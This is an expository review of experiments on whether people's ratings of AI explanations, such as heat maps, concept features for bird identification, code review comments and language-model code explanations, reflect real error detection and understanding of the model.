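Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, tested 320 lay users and 11 AI experts on everyday objects and dog breeds. Overall, heat maps were no more effective than similar training photographs. On dog breeds, people working with the AI and its heat maps did worse than the AI alone. A heat map over a dog's face shows a beginner that the face mattered, but not what that breed's face should look like.

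*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) reports a larger test with birds. Its 355 lay participants each judged 30 labels, about half of which were wrong. Everyone saw the photograph, the AI's label, its confidence and six sample pictures of the species it had named. Some also saw up to five similar training photographs, either plain or with boxes that linked parts of the bird to matching parts of each photograph.

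The table gives the results for three of the six groups, each with about 60 people. The 96% is calculated from the other figures.

| What participants saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 41% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 96% | 33% | 64.8% |
| Similar photographs with matching parts boxed | 86% | 53% | 69.7% |

Plain similar photographs made people more willing to accept the AI's labels, right or wrong, as written explanations did in the dermatology experiment. With boxes, people accepted slightly fewer right labels but rejected many more wrong ones, so they became better at telling the two apart. In one case, the AI mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain photographs accepted the label, and all three who saw boxes rejected it.

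The groups saw different birds and labels from different classifiers, so some errors may have been easier to spot than others. The classifiers also calculated their confidence in different ways. A closer comparison is with a group who saw photographs chosen by the same method as the boxed ones, but without the boxes. Their accuracy was 65.7%, which suggests that the boxes added about four percentage points. On everyday objects the boxes made no significant difference, and people who saw no explanation did best, perhaps because people can recognise such objects without help.

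Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons the boxes succeeded. First, the boxed photographs were more varied, so they contained more evidence against a wrong label. Second, some boxes fell on background or uninformative parts, which may have made people suspicious. If the second reason is right, participants used the boxes much as readers would use Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat maps.

Boxed parts also resemble the format that most of the Merlin interviewees liked best, so here the format people prefer may also help them catch errors. No experiment has measured both preference and error detection in the same people.

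*HIVE* (2022), by Kim, Meister, Ramaswamy and colleagues, had less encouraging results and bears more directly on ratings, because nearly 1,000 participants rated how convincing they found the explanations. These included heat maps and formats that match parts of a bird to parts of training photographs. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to pick the right answer from four, each with its own explanation, they were correct about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

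Participants also rated how similar the matched parts looked, and their judgments often differed from the model's. A model might match two patches by a texture or colour that a person ignores, or treat a wing and a patch of branch as alike. If a person thinks a match is poor, the model may have made a mistake, or it may only measure similarity differently. Low ratings for odd-looking matches are therefore ambiguous evidence about whether the model's answer is correct.

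### Steering the model

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) divided each photograph into a grid of 49 squares. Participants picked the squares the model should use, then watched its answer and explanation change. In the researchers' example, the model uses only a cardinal's body and classifies the bird as a summer tanager, a species whose males are also red. When someone adds the beak to the selection, the answer changes to cardinal.

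The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the model's original label was right. They weren't recruited for knowledge of birds, so most were presumably non-experts on birds. Those who could steer the model were right 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw fixed explanations. Both groups rejected only about 60% of the wrong labels.

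The lay participants in the 2022 experiment rejected 53% of wrong labels when shown the same kind of fixed explanation. The comparison is rough because the samples are separate, but training in machine learning doesn't seem to have made much difference.

Participants who steered the model apparently took a stable answer as a sign of a right one. They rejected a wrong label 53% of the time when the model kept it after being redirected, and 65% of the time when the model switched to the right species. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that steering added little because the birds were mostly large and central in the photographs, so the model was already attending to the right area. Also, someone who doesn't know which part of a bird matters has no good way to decide where to direct the model.

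### Features that a beginner can check

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, gave beginners that knowledge. A concept bottleneck model first detects a set of named features in a photograph, then predicts the species from those features alone. This makes the list of features a more faithful explanation than most. A user can also correct a feature and see whether the answer changes.

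The 342 participants, all members of the British public, each had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows in ten photographs. The model labeled eight of them correctly. One group had no help, and a second saw only the model's label. A third saw the label and six features, shown in blue if the model had detected them and grey if it hadn't. A fourth could switch the features on and off.

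Participants were right 73% of the time without help, 79% with the label, 82% with the features and 83% when they could change the features. Both groups that saw features did significantly better than the unaided group, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the label. The model was right 80% of the time, so people with features were only two or three points more accurate than the model.

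The next table separates the photographs that the model got right from those it got wrong. The figures marked "about" are calculated from rounded averages and could be off by four or five points.

| Help | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and features | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and features they could change | 89% | 60% |

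All the significant gains came on photographs that the model got right. On photographs it got wrong, every group with help seems to have done worse than the unaided group, although none of those differences was significant. Just displaying the features didn't help people catch the model's errors, even though the features were simple. Being able to change the features may have helped a little.

Lay people changed 33% of the features that the model had detected wrongly and only 5% of those it had detected correctly, which is the clearest evidence that they can judge an explanation. The difference is large for people who were new to both species. About a third of this group (30 of 86) never changed anything, so the others must have corrected about half of the wrong features.

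Participants who made at least one change averaged 86%, significantly better than the group with only the label. They may have been more conscientious, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because selecting participants the same way made no difference in a parallel experiment with emails.

The more accurate participants didn't trust the model more, and overall trust ratings were similar in all the groups. When asked whether the system could do the task better than a novice, people who had changed features gave a median rating of 4 out of 7, compared with 5 for people who saw only the label. This may be because correcting a model makes its mistakes visible. A developer who chose an interface by ratings on that item would have picked the one that led to less accurate answers.

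### What made the features checkable

To make the task manageable, Bogani and colleagues chose two species that beginners could learn to tell apart. From 112 annotated attributes, they kept only those that differed between the two species and dropped any that seemed subjective, such as the main colour of the body. They used only photographs in which every relevant part of the bird was visible. Two of the researchers labelled the features independently and agreed 90% of the time.

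Before they started, all participants saw three sample photographs of each species. Only the groups with features also read a definition of each feature, saw which part of the bird it referred to, and learned which species it indicated. Some of the difference between 73% and 82% may therefore come from knowing what to look for, rather than from seeing what the model had detected in each photograph. A group that received this training but no AI help would have shown whether it did.

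A participant who checked the features and corrected any errors would also usually arrive at the right species. When the researchers gave the model the official features in place of its own detections, it identified all 59 test photographs correctly, partly because the official features describe each species rather than each photograph. By contrast, a correct list of a mole's features wouldn't be enough to diagnose it.

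The researchers also renamed some features to make the list easier to understand, but a few of the new names mean something else. "Brown crown" became "crested head", which changes a colour to a shape, and a feature of the nape, at the back of the neck, became one of the eyebrow. The detector had learned from the original annotations, so these changes made the explanation less faithful to it. A participant who checked for a crest was not checking for the brown crown that the detector had learned to find.

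The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and about two thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. The people who remained in that group were probably unusually attentive, so the experiment may understate how much the AI helped.

In the email experiment, 363 people decided whether messages were fraudulent, with the help of vaguer features such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". The researchers agreed on these features only 74% of the time. Participants were also less able to tell which features had been wrongly detected, changing 22% of those and 9% of the others. Yet when the model was wrong, people who saw the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. Showing the clearer sparrow features had brought no such gain. Perhaps people already know a good deal about suspicious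 emails and so thought again when a feature looked doubtful, whereas those identifying sparrows had only the key.

### What untrained people notice by themselves

Lay people can sometimes find the distinguishing feature without an identification key. In *Fine-Grained Crowdsourcing for Fine-Grained Recognition*, Deng, Krause and Fei-Fei (2013) built an online game in which players sorted a heavily blurred photograph into one of two categories. Players could reveal small circles of the photograph in full detail but lost points for each one, so they had a reason to reveal only what they needed to choose a category. The regions they chose improved a computer's performance at recognizing birds.

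The players had two advantages that people rating explanations usually lack. They knew which two species they were choosing between, so they could compare them and ignore shared features, and they were penalized for looking at useless regions. Someone who sees a single photograph labelled "purple finch" and rates the explanation "red head and breast" has no house finch to compare it with, and faces no penalty for giving a high score to a feature that both species share.

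Van Horn and colleagues found that citizen scientists, volunteers with a keen interest in birds, labelled photographs significantly more accurately than paid crowd workers. These volunteers are often amateurs, but they have learned the field marks, so they aren't lay raters. A platform that recruits "non-experts" from among birdwatchers will therefore get quite different ratings from one that recruits the general public.

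## Whether high ratings mean that people understand the model

In the experiments with X-rays, moles and birds, people had to judge whether an answer was right. But in questionnaires about explanations, people often rate whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI works. Someone could truthfully say it did and still miss the AI's errors, so poor error detection doesn't prove such ratings wrong. To check the ratings, researchers ask people to predict what the AI will do.

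### Predicting the model's answer

In a forward simulation test, participants first study practice cases together with the model's answers. They then get new cases, usually with explanations but without the answers, and predict what the model will answer. The researchers compare each prediction with the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

The scoring makes this a test of understanding the model rather than the domain. Suppose an app calls every reddish finch in a conifer a purple finch. Someone who has worked this out will score a point by predicting "purple finch" for a house finch on a spruce branch, while an ornithologist who recognises the house finch and expects the app to do the same will lose a point.

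But the ornithologist loses points only when the app is wrong. If it is right nine times in ten, she can score 90% by naming the birds herself and ignoring the explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore balanced the cases that the model got right and wrong, so that someone who always gave the true answer would score 50% on a two-way choice. They also explained one set of cases and tested people on another, because an explanation can give away the model's answer. In a second test, counterfactual simulation, people saw a case with the model's answer and an explanation, then predicted the model's answer to an altered version.

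Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can succeed without using the explanation, in which case their success does not measure whether it was useful.

### Explanations of known faithfulness

With a real model, nobody knows exactly how faithful an explanation is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing the AI. They generated wavering curves, each 200 points long, and added a peak or a valley 30 points long to each one at a random place. The invented AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. Each curve also had other random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly pick out the added one by eye.

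A heat map over the curve marked where the added feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants had to look at the shape under the highlight and learn what it meant. The researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that it overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. They call this overlap "correctness", but it measures the map's faithfulness.

Each of the 200 participants saw maps at one of the four levels. They made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without seeing its answers. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards, they described the rule they thought the AI followed.

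| Overlap with the true feature | Average accuracy in predicting the AI | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7.

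Of the 51 people who saw fully faithful maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than guessing. The averages don't show this split. Nobody who saw maps with 70% or 55% overlap scored above 75%. Unfaithful maps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

People who predicted well didn't always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 who predicted best, 12 described it correctly, nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the highlight without being able to put the rule into words. Forward simulation is therefore only a partial measure of understanding, though it is more demanding than asking people whether they understand.

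### When the ratings went with understanding

Baer and colleagues also asked participants how much they agreed with five statements about the explanations, including one about understanding how the AI works. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (r = .65 to .83), which suggests that people were mostly reporting a single overall impression.

With fully faithful maps, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict the AI better (r = .28 to .43). At lower levels of faithfulness, most correlations were close to zero. Even with 55% overlap, where people did barely better than guessing, 37% agreed they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully faithful maps.

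Developers usually collect ratings to find out whether their explanations are any good. But if ratings reflect understanding only when the explanations are faithful, developers who can't check faithfulness first can't tell whether a high rating came from a user who understood a faithful explanation or from one who was satisfied with a misleading one.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence on accuracy because it comes from an exploratory analysis with about 50 people per level. At the two lowest levels, there was also little understanding for the ratings to reflect. If everyone guessed on 20 questions with two possible answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviations at those levels were 13.1 and 12.5 points, so most of the differences between people's scores were probably due to luck, which no rating could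 predict.

The 85% level is more informative because some people understood more than others (the standard deviation at that level was 17.9 points). Yet most ratings had almost no relationship with accuracy. The strongest correlation was .25, for helpfulness, which is not reliably different from .43 in samples this small. The link between ratings and understanding may well disappear as soon as explanations become slightly unfaithful, but the result needs replication.

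Average ratings fell somewhat as the explanations became less faithful, so these averages may still help to compare whole sets of explanations. But these participants had seen the AI's answers during practice and could find out whether the highlight was useful, while someone who rates a single explanation on a screen gets no such feedback.

### Earlier tests

Hase and Bansal had already found that ratings didn't predict how much explanations helped, at least in counterfactual simulation. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a model would classify a film review as positive or negative, and others predicted whether it would put a person's income above $50,000. The students made predictions before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation.

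One kind of explanation, a composite, combined the other four. Students rated it among the best, but it raised their accuracy by only 3.8 points on reviews and 0.3 points on incomes, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. The margins of error were about 10 points either way, so the true gains could be larger. Only two of the study's 20 comparisons showed a significant improvement, and chance alone would produce about one. The ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped, though the study measured this imprecisely.

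People's confidence may be no better a guide to their understanding than their ratings are. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used saliency maps to decide which of two concepts had mattered more to a model. The researchers knew the approximate answer because of how they had trained the models. The workers chose the right concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

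Other experiments suggest that people often gain little understanding from saliency maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that people learned from the maps about some features the model responded to, but the maps helped them very little in predicting its answers for new images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) trained people with saliency maps and then asked them to predict the answers of several image classifiers. They found no clear link between how faithful the maps were on computed metrics and how well people predicted, and on some sets of images people predicted worse with the more faithful maps. The methods for making the maps also differed in appearance and complexity, so faithfulness may not have caused the worse predictions.

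Buçinca and colleagues found that participants preferred the format with which they caught fewer errors. They also warned that results on "proxy tasks" such as forward simulation, in which people predict the AI's output, may not carry over to real decisions. For example, a format can show clearly that an app relies on trees without helping anyone name the bird. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps, repeats the warning but defends such tasks as informative for developers and for people who evaluate the safety of computer vision systems. That seems right, since their job is to anticipate what the model will do.

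### Three ways to choose a heat map

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, performance and computed metrics in one experiment. They tested three common kinds of heat map. Grad-CAM colours broad regions of a picture, LIME picks out separate patches, and Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, who probably knew more about AI than most people.

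Each participant worked with one kind of map. In each of 12 rounds, they saw three pictures from one category with their maps and estimated how often the classifier got that category right. They then predicted which of six more pictures it would classify correctly.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
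| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed metrics on which it did best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds of map. People estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, while Guided Backpropagation scored best on the computed metrics. A developer could therefore have justified choosing either method, or concluding that there was no difference, depending on the measure. The metrics are not a safe substitute for testing people either, because for at least one kind of map, better scores on several metrics went with worse estimates.

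However, people did not rate the less helpful maps higher. Their ratings did not reflect an advantage of only two or three points, and part of that advantage may come from the display, since Kares and colleagues laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible picture but gave the Guided Backpropagation maps no background. The high satisfaction is more worrying than the lack of differences in the ratings. People gave the maps nearly 4 out of 5 while getting 37% to 40% of their predictions wrong, when guessing would get about half wrong.

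### The case against plausibility as a standard

Developers often select explanations for plausibility without asking anyone for a rating, for example by measuring how much a heat map overlaps the region a person has marked. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods. About a third offered only examples as evidence, and about a fifth included a user study. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, point out that plausibility was the most common criterion among the papers with quantitative tests (68 of 181).

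The main objection to plausibility ratings is that raters favour explanations that match their existing beliefs, which hides faults in the model. If an app identifies finches by the trees they sit in, the faithful explanation is about trees, and raters will mark it down. A developer who selects for plausibility will discard that explanation, even though it exposes the fault, and keep one about wine-red feathers.

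Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, call this the pitfall of plausibility. They took an untrained image classifier and altered photographs, too slightly for people to notice, until it classified 99.96% of them correctly. Grad-CAM maps of its decisions looked far less sensible than those for a trained classifier. Someone who judged the maps by appearance would blame Grad-CAM, but they may have shown faithfully that the classifier worked strangely.

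Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods produce maps that don't depend on the model. They compare these methods to edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a picture. Such a map can look convincing because it outlines the bird, even though it would look the same for a classifier that had learned nothing.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh add an argument about people and AI working together. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy and *H* the person's accuracy alone. Suppose the person accepts a share *q* of the AI's answers and otherwise uses their own. If they accept right and wrong answers equally often, then:

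accuracy together = *qA* + (1 − *q*)*H*

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the higher of *A* and *H*. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and *q* is 60%, the result is 76%. More plausible explanations might raise *q*, but they couldn't raise the result above 80%, the AI's accuracy on its own.

To do better than both, people have to accept the AI's right answers more often than its wrong ones. If the same person accepted 90% of the right answers and only 40% of the wrong ones, the pair would be right 86% of the time, provided the person is as accurate on the rejected cases as on the others. Explanations help with this only if they are more convincing when the AI is right. The index *D* uses ratings to measure whether they are.

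The argument depends on the assumption that plausible explanations make people accept more answers, and the evidence for this is indirect. Jin, Li and Hamarneh reanalysed data from 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours from scans with the help of an AI and its heat maps. The surgeons rated from 0 to 10 how closely each map matched their clinical judgment. The average was 6.5 when their final diagnosis agreed with the AI's and 3.8 when it didn't. But a surgeon who already agreed with the AI would probably have rated its map higher, so agreement may have caused the higher ratings rather than the reverse.

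### The case for plausibility

Defenders reply that an explanation is useless if its reader can't make sense of it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation has to be intelligible to be useful, and plausible to be intelligible. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility necessary for every purpose of explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues list it as a desirable quality because it helps people interpret and accept explanations.

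In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI that recommends a change in a patient's medication and explains it with the numbers "age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15". These may describe the calculation accurately, but a practitioner can't tell from them why the change makes clinical sense. Meske and colleagues want explanations in terms that practitioners use and, where appropriate, would put "contextual plausibility" ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm.

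Jin, Li and Hamarneh have a good reply to the claim that an explanation must be plausible. Their example is a classifier that recognises bees by the flowers around them. A heat map over the flowers puzzles people, but adding a caption that names the flowers makes the reason clear. The explanation is then intelligible but not plausible, since nobody thinks that flowers make an insect a bee. Readers can therefore understand an explanation without accepting the reason it gives, as long as they know the terms it uses.

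The reply does little to weaken the medication example, because the practitioner needs a clinical reason as well as a readable account of the calculation. But a good clinical reason for the change may have played no part in the AI's recommendation. Meske and colleagues recognise this risk and offer their approach as a complement to methods that show how the model works. Their evidence comes from fieldwork with six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts, which can show what people want from explanations but not whether explanations improve their decisions.

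The two sides are closer than they appear, because Jin, Li and Hamarneh would still collect plausibility scores. They would judge a method by how well those scores separate the AI's good decisions from its bad ones. In their earlier work on brain tumours, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the AI's decisions was only about 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 heat-map methods. Plausibility can be useful evidence about a model that nobody has tuned to look plausible, but if developers reward plausibility directly, a high score may mean only that the tuning worked.

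### Whose sense of plausibility

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) discusses the explanations that language models give for their own answers. It argues that evaluations of plausibility ignore the rater's expertise. Technical terms in a medical explanation may convince a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed or the content invented. The paper concludes that researchers should consider the rater's background when they collect and assess plausibility scores.

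This is an illustration rather than an experimental result, and the part about technical terms is doubtful because jargon raised lay ratings no more than plain mentions of the brain did in the psychology experiments. The broader point has better support, since the doctors and students in Han and colleagues' study responded to misplaced heat maps only when they knew what to look for.

The force of the objection to plausibility also depends on the rater's expertise. A radiologist who gives an explanation a low rating because it conflicts with her beliefs has often found an error, though she may also be marking down an accurate account of a model that works in an unusual way. A lay rater has fewer beliefs about lungs that an explanation could contradict, so a high rating from that person rules out far fewer errors.

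Even experts can disagree for good reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that several explanations of one decision can all be valid, especially when the task is ambiguous. If a test measures plausibility by closeness to one person's explanation, other valid explanations will score lower.

### What remains open in specialist domains

Most of the prediction experiments used tasks that need no specialist training, such as film reviews, incomes and everyday pictures. Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge, and they list domain expertise as a question for later work. Expertise could help people see what a highlighted feature means, but it could also mislead them, for example if an ornithologist assumes that the app looks at the bird when it doesn't.

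Understanding a model may do little to help lay people spot its errors in a specialist field. Someone could learn that a chest X-ray model answers "pneumonia" whenever its heat map covers the lower lung, and predict its answers perfectly without knowing whether any of them are right. Similarly, a person who knows that an app uses trees to tell two species of finch apart won't see that it is unreliable without also knowing that both species sit in conifers. A lay rater may therefore truthfully report understanding a model and still be unable to supervise it.

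The invented AI was also never wrong, so a faithful map of its decisions always pointed to the right feature for the task. Real models can be wrong for reasons that an explanation describes accurately. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations separately. In a specialist field, researchers could do this by training a model to rely on a marker they added to some images. Experts and lay people could then rate the explanations, predict the model's answers and judge whether those answers were right. None of the experiments described here took all three measurements from the same people.

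## Code review and explanations of code

Before a change to a program goes into use, another developer usually reads it and comments on particular lines, a process called code review. For each comment, the developer who wrote the change alters the code, argues or does nothing. Comments range from warnings that the program will crash to objections to a blank line. AI systems now write many of these comments.

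Readers can often test a claim about a bug immediately, unlike most claims about a mole or an X-ray. For example, a developer who doubts that a program fails on an empty list can run it on one. Researchers could therefore sort review comments into true and false ones and check whether people rate the true ones higher. Most of the studies in this section instead recorded whether people liked a comment or acted on it.

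### One function, two comments

In an invented example, a shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more, and a developer submits this function to calculate what the customer pays:

```python
def final_price(x):
    if x > 100:
        return x * 0.9
    return x
```

One reviewer comments on the first line: "`x` is a poor name. Call it `order_total`." Another comments on the second line: "An order of exactly $100 gets no discount. Use `>=`."

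The first comment is about style. Anyone can see that `x` is a vague name, but renaming it wouldn't change any of the prices the function returns. The second is about a boundary error. For an order of $100, the function returns 100, when the customer should pay $90. It gives the right price for orders of $50 and $150, so a tester who tried only those would miss the error.

Both comments are true, so they should get the same rating for factual correctness. A third reviewer might write, "An order of $0 will crash this function." A lay rater who only reads the comments might score this one the same as the comment about $100 because they sound so similar. But when run with an order of $0, the function returns 0, so the third comment is false. With enough true and false comments, researchers could calculate the index *D*, the gap between the average ratings of the true comments and the false ones.

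Testing can't settle every review comment, because someone still has to say what the program should do. If the shop gave the discount only on orders above $100, the code would be right and the second comment wrong. There is also no test for whether `order_total` is a better name than `x`.

### What authors call useful

Bird and Bacchelli found in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* that developers and managers at Microsoft saw finding defects as the main reason for code review, but that the reviews were less about defects than expected. A comment can therefore be useful to the code's author without pointing out a bug.

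For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird asked seven Microsoft developers to rate 145 comments that reviewers had left on the developers' recent changes. The developers rated almost 69% as useful or somewhat useful. They rated most comments that identified functional defects, where the program does the wrong thing, as useful. They rated comments about indentation, naming or typos as either useful or somewhat useful, because fixing these problems helps whoever maintains the code later.

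The comments that code authors rated "not useful" included false alarms, but also praise, reviewers' questions and remarks about work that could wait, which may be true. Because authors dismiss some comments that correctly point out a problem and value others that find no defect, their ratings don't reliably show whether a comment has correctly identified a problem.

Bosu and colleagues regard the code's author as the best judge of whether a review comment helped. That is reasonable, but less so for judging whether a reported bug is real, since the author is also the person who overlooked it.

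To study more comments than they could ask about, the researchers built a classifier. Its most important input was whether the code's author later made a change within one line of the comment. The researchers counted "somewhat useful" comments as useful, so a suggestion about spacing is in the same group as the discovery of a crash. The classifier rated 65.5% of about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects as useful.

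That figure is probably somewhat high. When five developers rated 125 comments on their own code, they called 28 of them not useful, and the published results imply that the classifier labelled 14 of those 28 useful. This could happen with the shop's function, for example, if the author ignored the comment about `x` and only changed `>` to `>=`. The change would still be within one line of the ignored comment, so the comment would appear to have worked.

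### Reviewers with more experience

Reviewers at Microsoft wrote useful comments much more often on code they knew. When they had reviewed a file before, 65% to 71% of their comments were useful, compared with 32% to 37% when they had not. The share rose until about the fifth review of a file and then levelled off at 70% to 80%. In four of the five projects, new employees' comments also became more useful over their first year.

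Part of the gap may arise because newcomers ask more questions, which authors rated as not useful even though the answers may help the reviewer. Authors may also act more readily on a comment from someone who knows the code, whether or not the comment is right. A measure based on code changes therefore can't separate the quality of a comment from trust in the reviewer.

Turzo and Bosu (2023) got different results in a later study, *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* They labelled 2,500 comments from an open-source project and surveyed 160 developers in the wider OpenDev community. Whether a reviewer had reviewed a file before had no detectable effect on how useful their comments were. Comments from reviewers who had written more code for the project were more useful, and were less likely to be false alarms relative to reports of functional defects.

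These results call for some caution because the statistical model explained very little of the variation in usefulness. Turzo and Bosu also gave each useful comment the average survey rating for its category, so a comment pointing out a vital correction to the documentation scored the same as one pointing out a misplaced comma.

The survey is more informative. Developers rated categories of comment based on short definitions, then rated two real examples of each without seeing the category. The table shows both ratings on a five-point scale.

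| Category | Rated from definition | Rated from examples | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical errors | 4.51 | 3.71 | 2.3% |
| Failures to check for invalid values | 3.81 | 4.50 | 3.7% |
| Questions about the code | 4.08 | 3.89 | 13.6% |
| Documentation | 3.83 | 3.63 | 33.3% |
| Layout, such as blank lines | 3.12 | 2.71 | 3.9% |

Logical errors ranked first when developers rated definitions of the categories but tenth when they rated examples, while failures to check for invalid values went from eighth to first. Each category had two examples, so the choice of examples could explain much of the difference. Still, it suggests that the kinds of comment people say they value may not be the ones they rate highly when they see actual comments.

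When asked what makes a review useful, respondents most often mentioned finding defects (44%), but fewer than one comment in five reported a functional problem. Another 28% of respondents mentioned language, such as whether a comment was respectful, constructive or easy to understand. A rude comment about a real bug could get a lower rating than a polite one about the same bug. This would make sense if developers are rating how well they can work with the reviewer, but it makes the rating a worse guide to whether the bug exists.

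### The reasons that reviewers give

Many review comments contain no explanation to rate. *Explaining Explanations* (Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined 793 comments from eight projects, including Android and Chromium. Of these, 42% only suggested a change. About 48% gave a reason, usually alongside a suggestion, and the rest gave neither.

A missing reason can slow a review. In one exchange, a reviewer wrote "Let's remove this" and the author didn't understand why. The author made the change only after the reviewer pointed to a similar example. In another, a reviewer asked an author to declare a variable and gave a benefit of doing so. The author questioned the need, then complied when the reviewer cited a project rule. Both authors did what the reviewer wanted, but that doesn't show that the explanation they accepted was more accurate than the one before it.

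Of 298 explanations, 40% stated an issue with the code, 25% gave a benefit of the suggested change, 10% cited a rule or principle, and only 3% discussed what might happen in future. Novice and experienced reviewers gave reasons about equally often, but novices relied more on stating the issue, while experienced reviewers gave a wider range of reasons and were more likely to mention future consequences.

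Remarks about future consequences are easy to imitate, though a reader might reasonably take them as a sign that the reviewer knows the project. Widyasari and colleagues gave ChatGPT a reviewer's comment, the code and a type of explanation, and it produced a correct explanation of that type in nearly all of 90 cases. ChatGPT started from a human reviewer's diagnosis, so the study tested its ability to reword a diagnosis, not to find bugs. A model could reword a mistaken diagnosis in the same way, and a lay rater who looked for signs of experience would find them there too.

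### Beginners rating explanations of code

The people who rated code explanations in the following studies had at least begun to learn programming. Lay raters who have never programmed would probably find it harder to check an explanation against the code.

In *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models*, Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues (2023) had 954 first-year students rate explanations of three short functions. Each student saw four explanations drawn at random from a pool of 54, half written by other students and half by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. On five-point scales, the students rated GPT-3's explanations as easier to understand (4.12 against 3.75) and more accurate (4.00 against 3.78). The two sets were about equally long, so length doesn't explain GPT-3's higher ratings.

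Length did seem to matter within each set. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, GPT-3's lowest-rated explanation was a single sentence: "This code snippet returns the largest value in an array of integers." This is correct, and students found it almost as easy to understand as GPT-3's highest-rated explanation, which was longer and went step by step (4.1 against 4.2). But they rated its accuracy only 3.7, against 4.5 for the longer one. They may have taken "an accurate summary" to mean a complete one, in which case the question about factual correctness partly measured detail.

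Leinonen and colleagues used only code that they considered correct, so the ratings can't show whether students would spot an explanation that missed a bug. However, one of the functions, which averages the negative numbers in a list, divides zero by zero if the list has none. A step-by-step explanation could describe every line accurately and still not mention this.

More experienced programmers may give explanations of code lower ratings. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked five programmers with one year of experience and five with three years to score AI explanations of faults in beginners' programs. The less experienced group gave higher scores for readability, usefulness, conciseness, relevance and accuracy. The more experienced group's scores differed more between commercial and open models, especially for conciseness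 and relevance.

With five people in each group, one or two generous raters could have produced much of this difference. The task was also easier than judging an unfamiliar comment. The researchers chose only cases where the AI had located the fault correctly, and showed everyone the corrected code and a test that the faulty version failed. The more experienced programmers may have been better at noticing padding, but the study can't show whether they were better at noticing errors.

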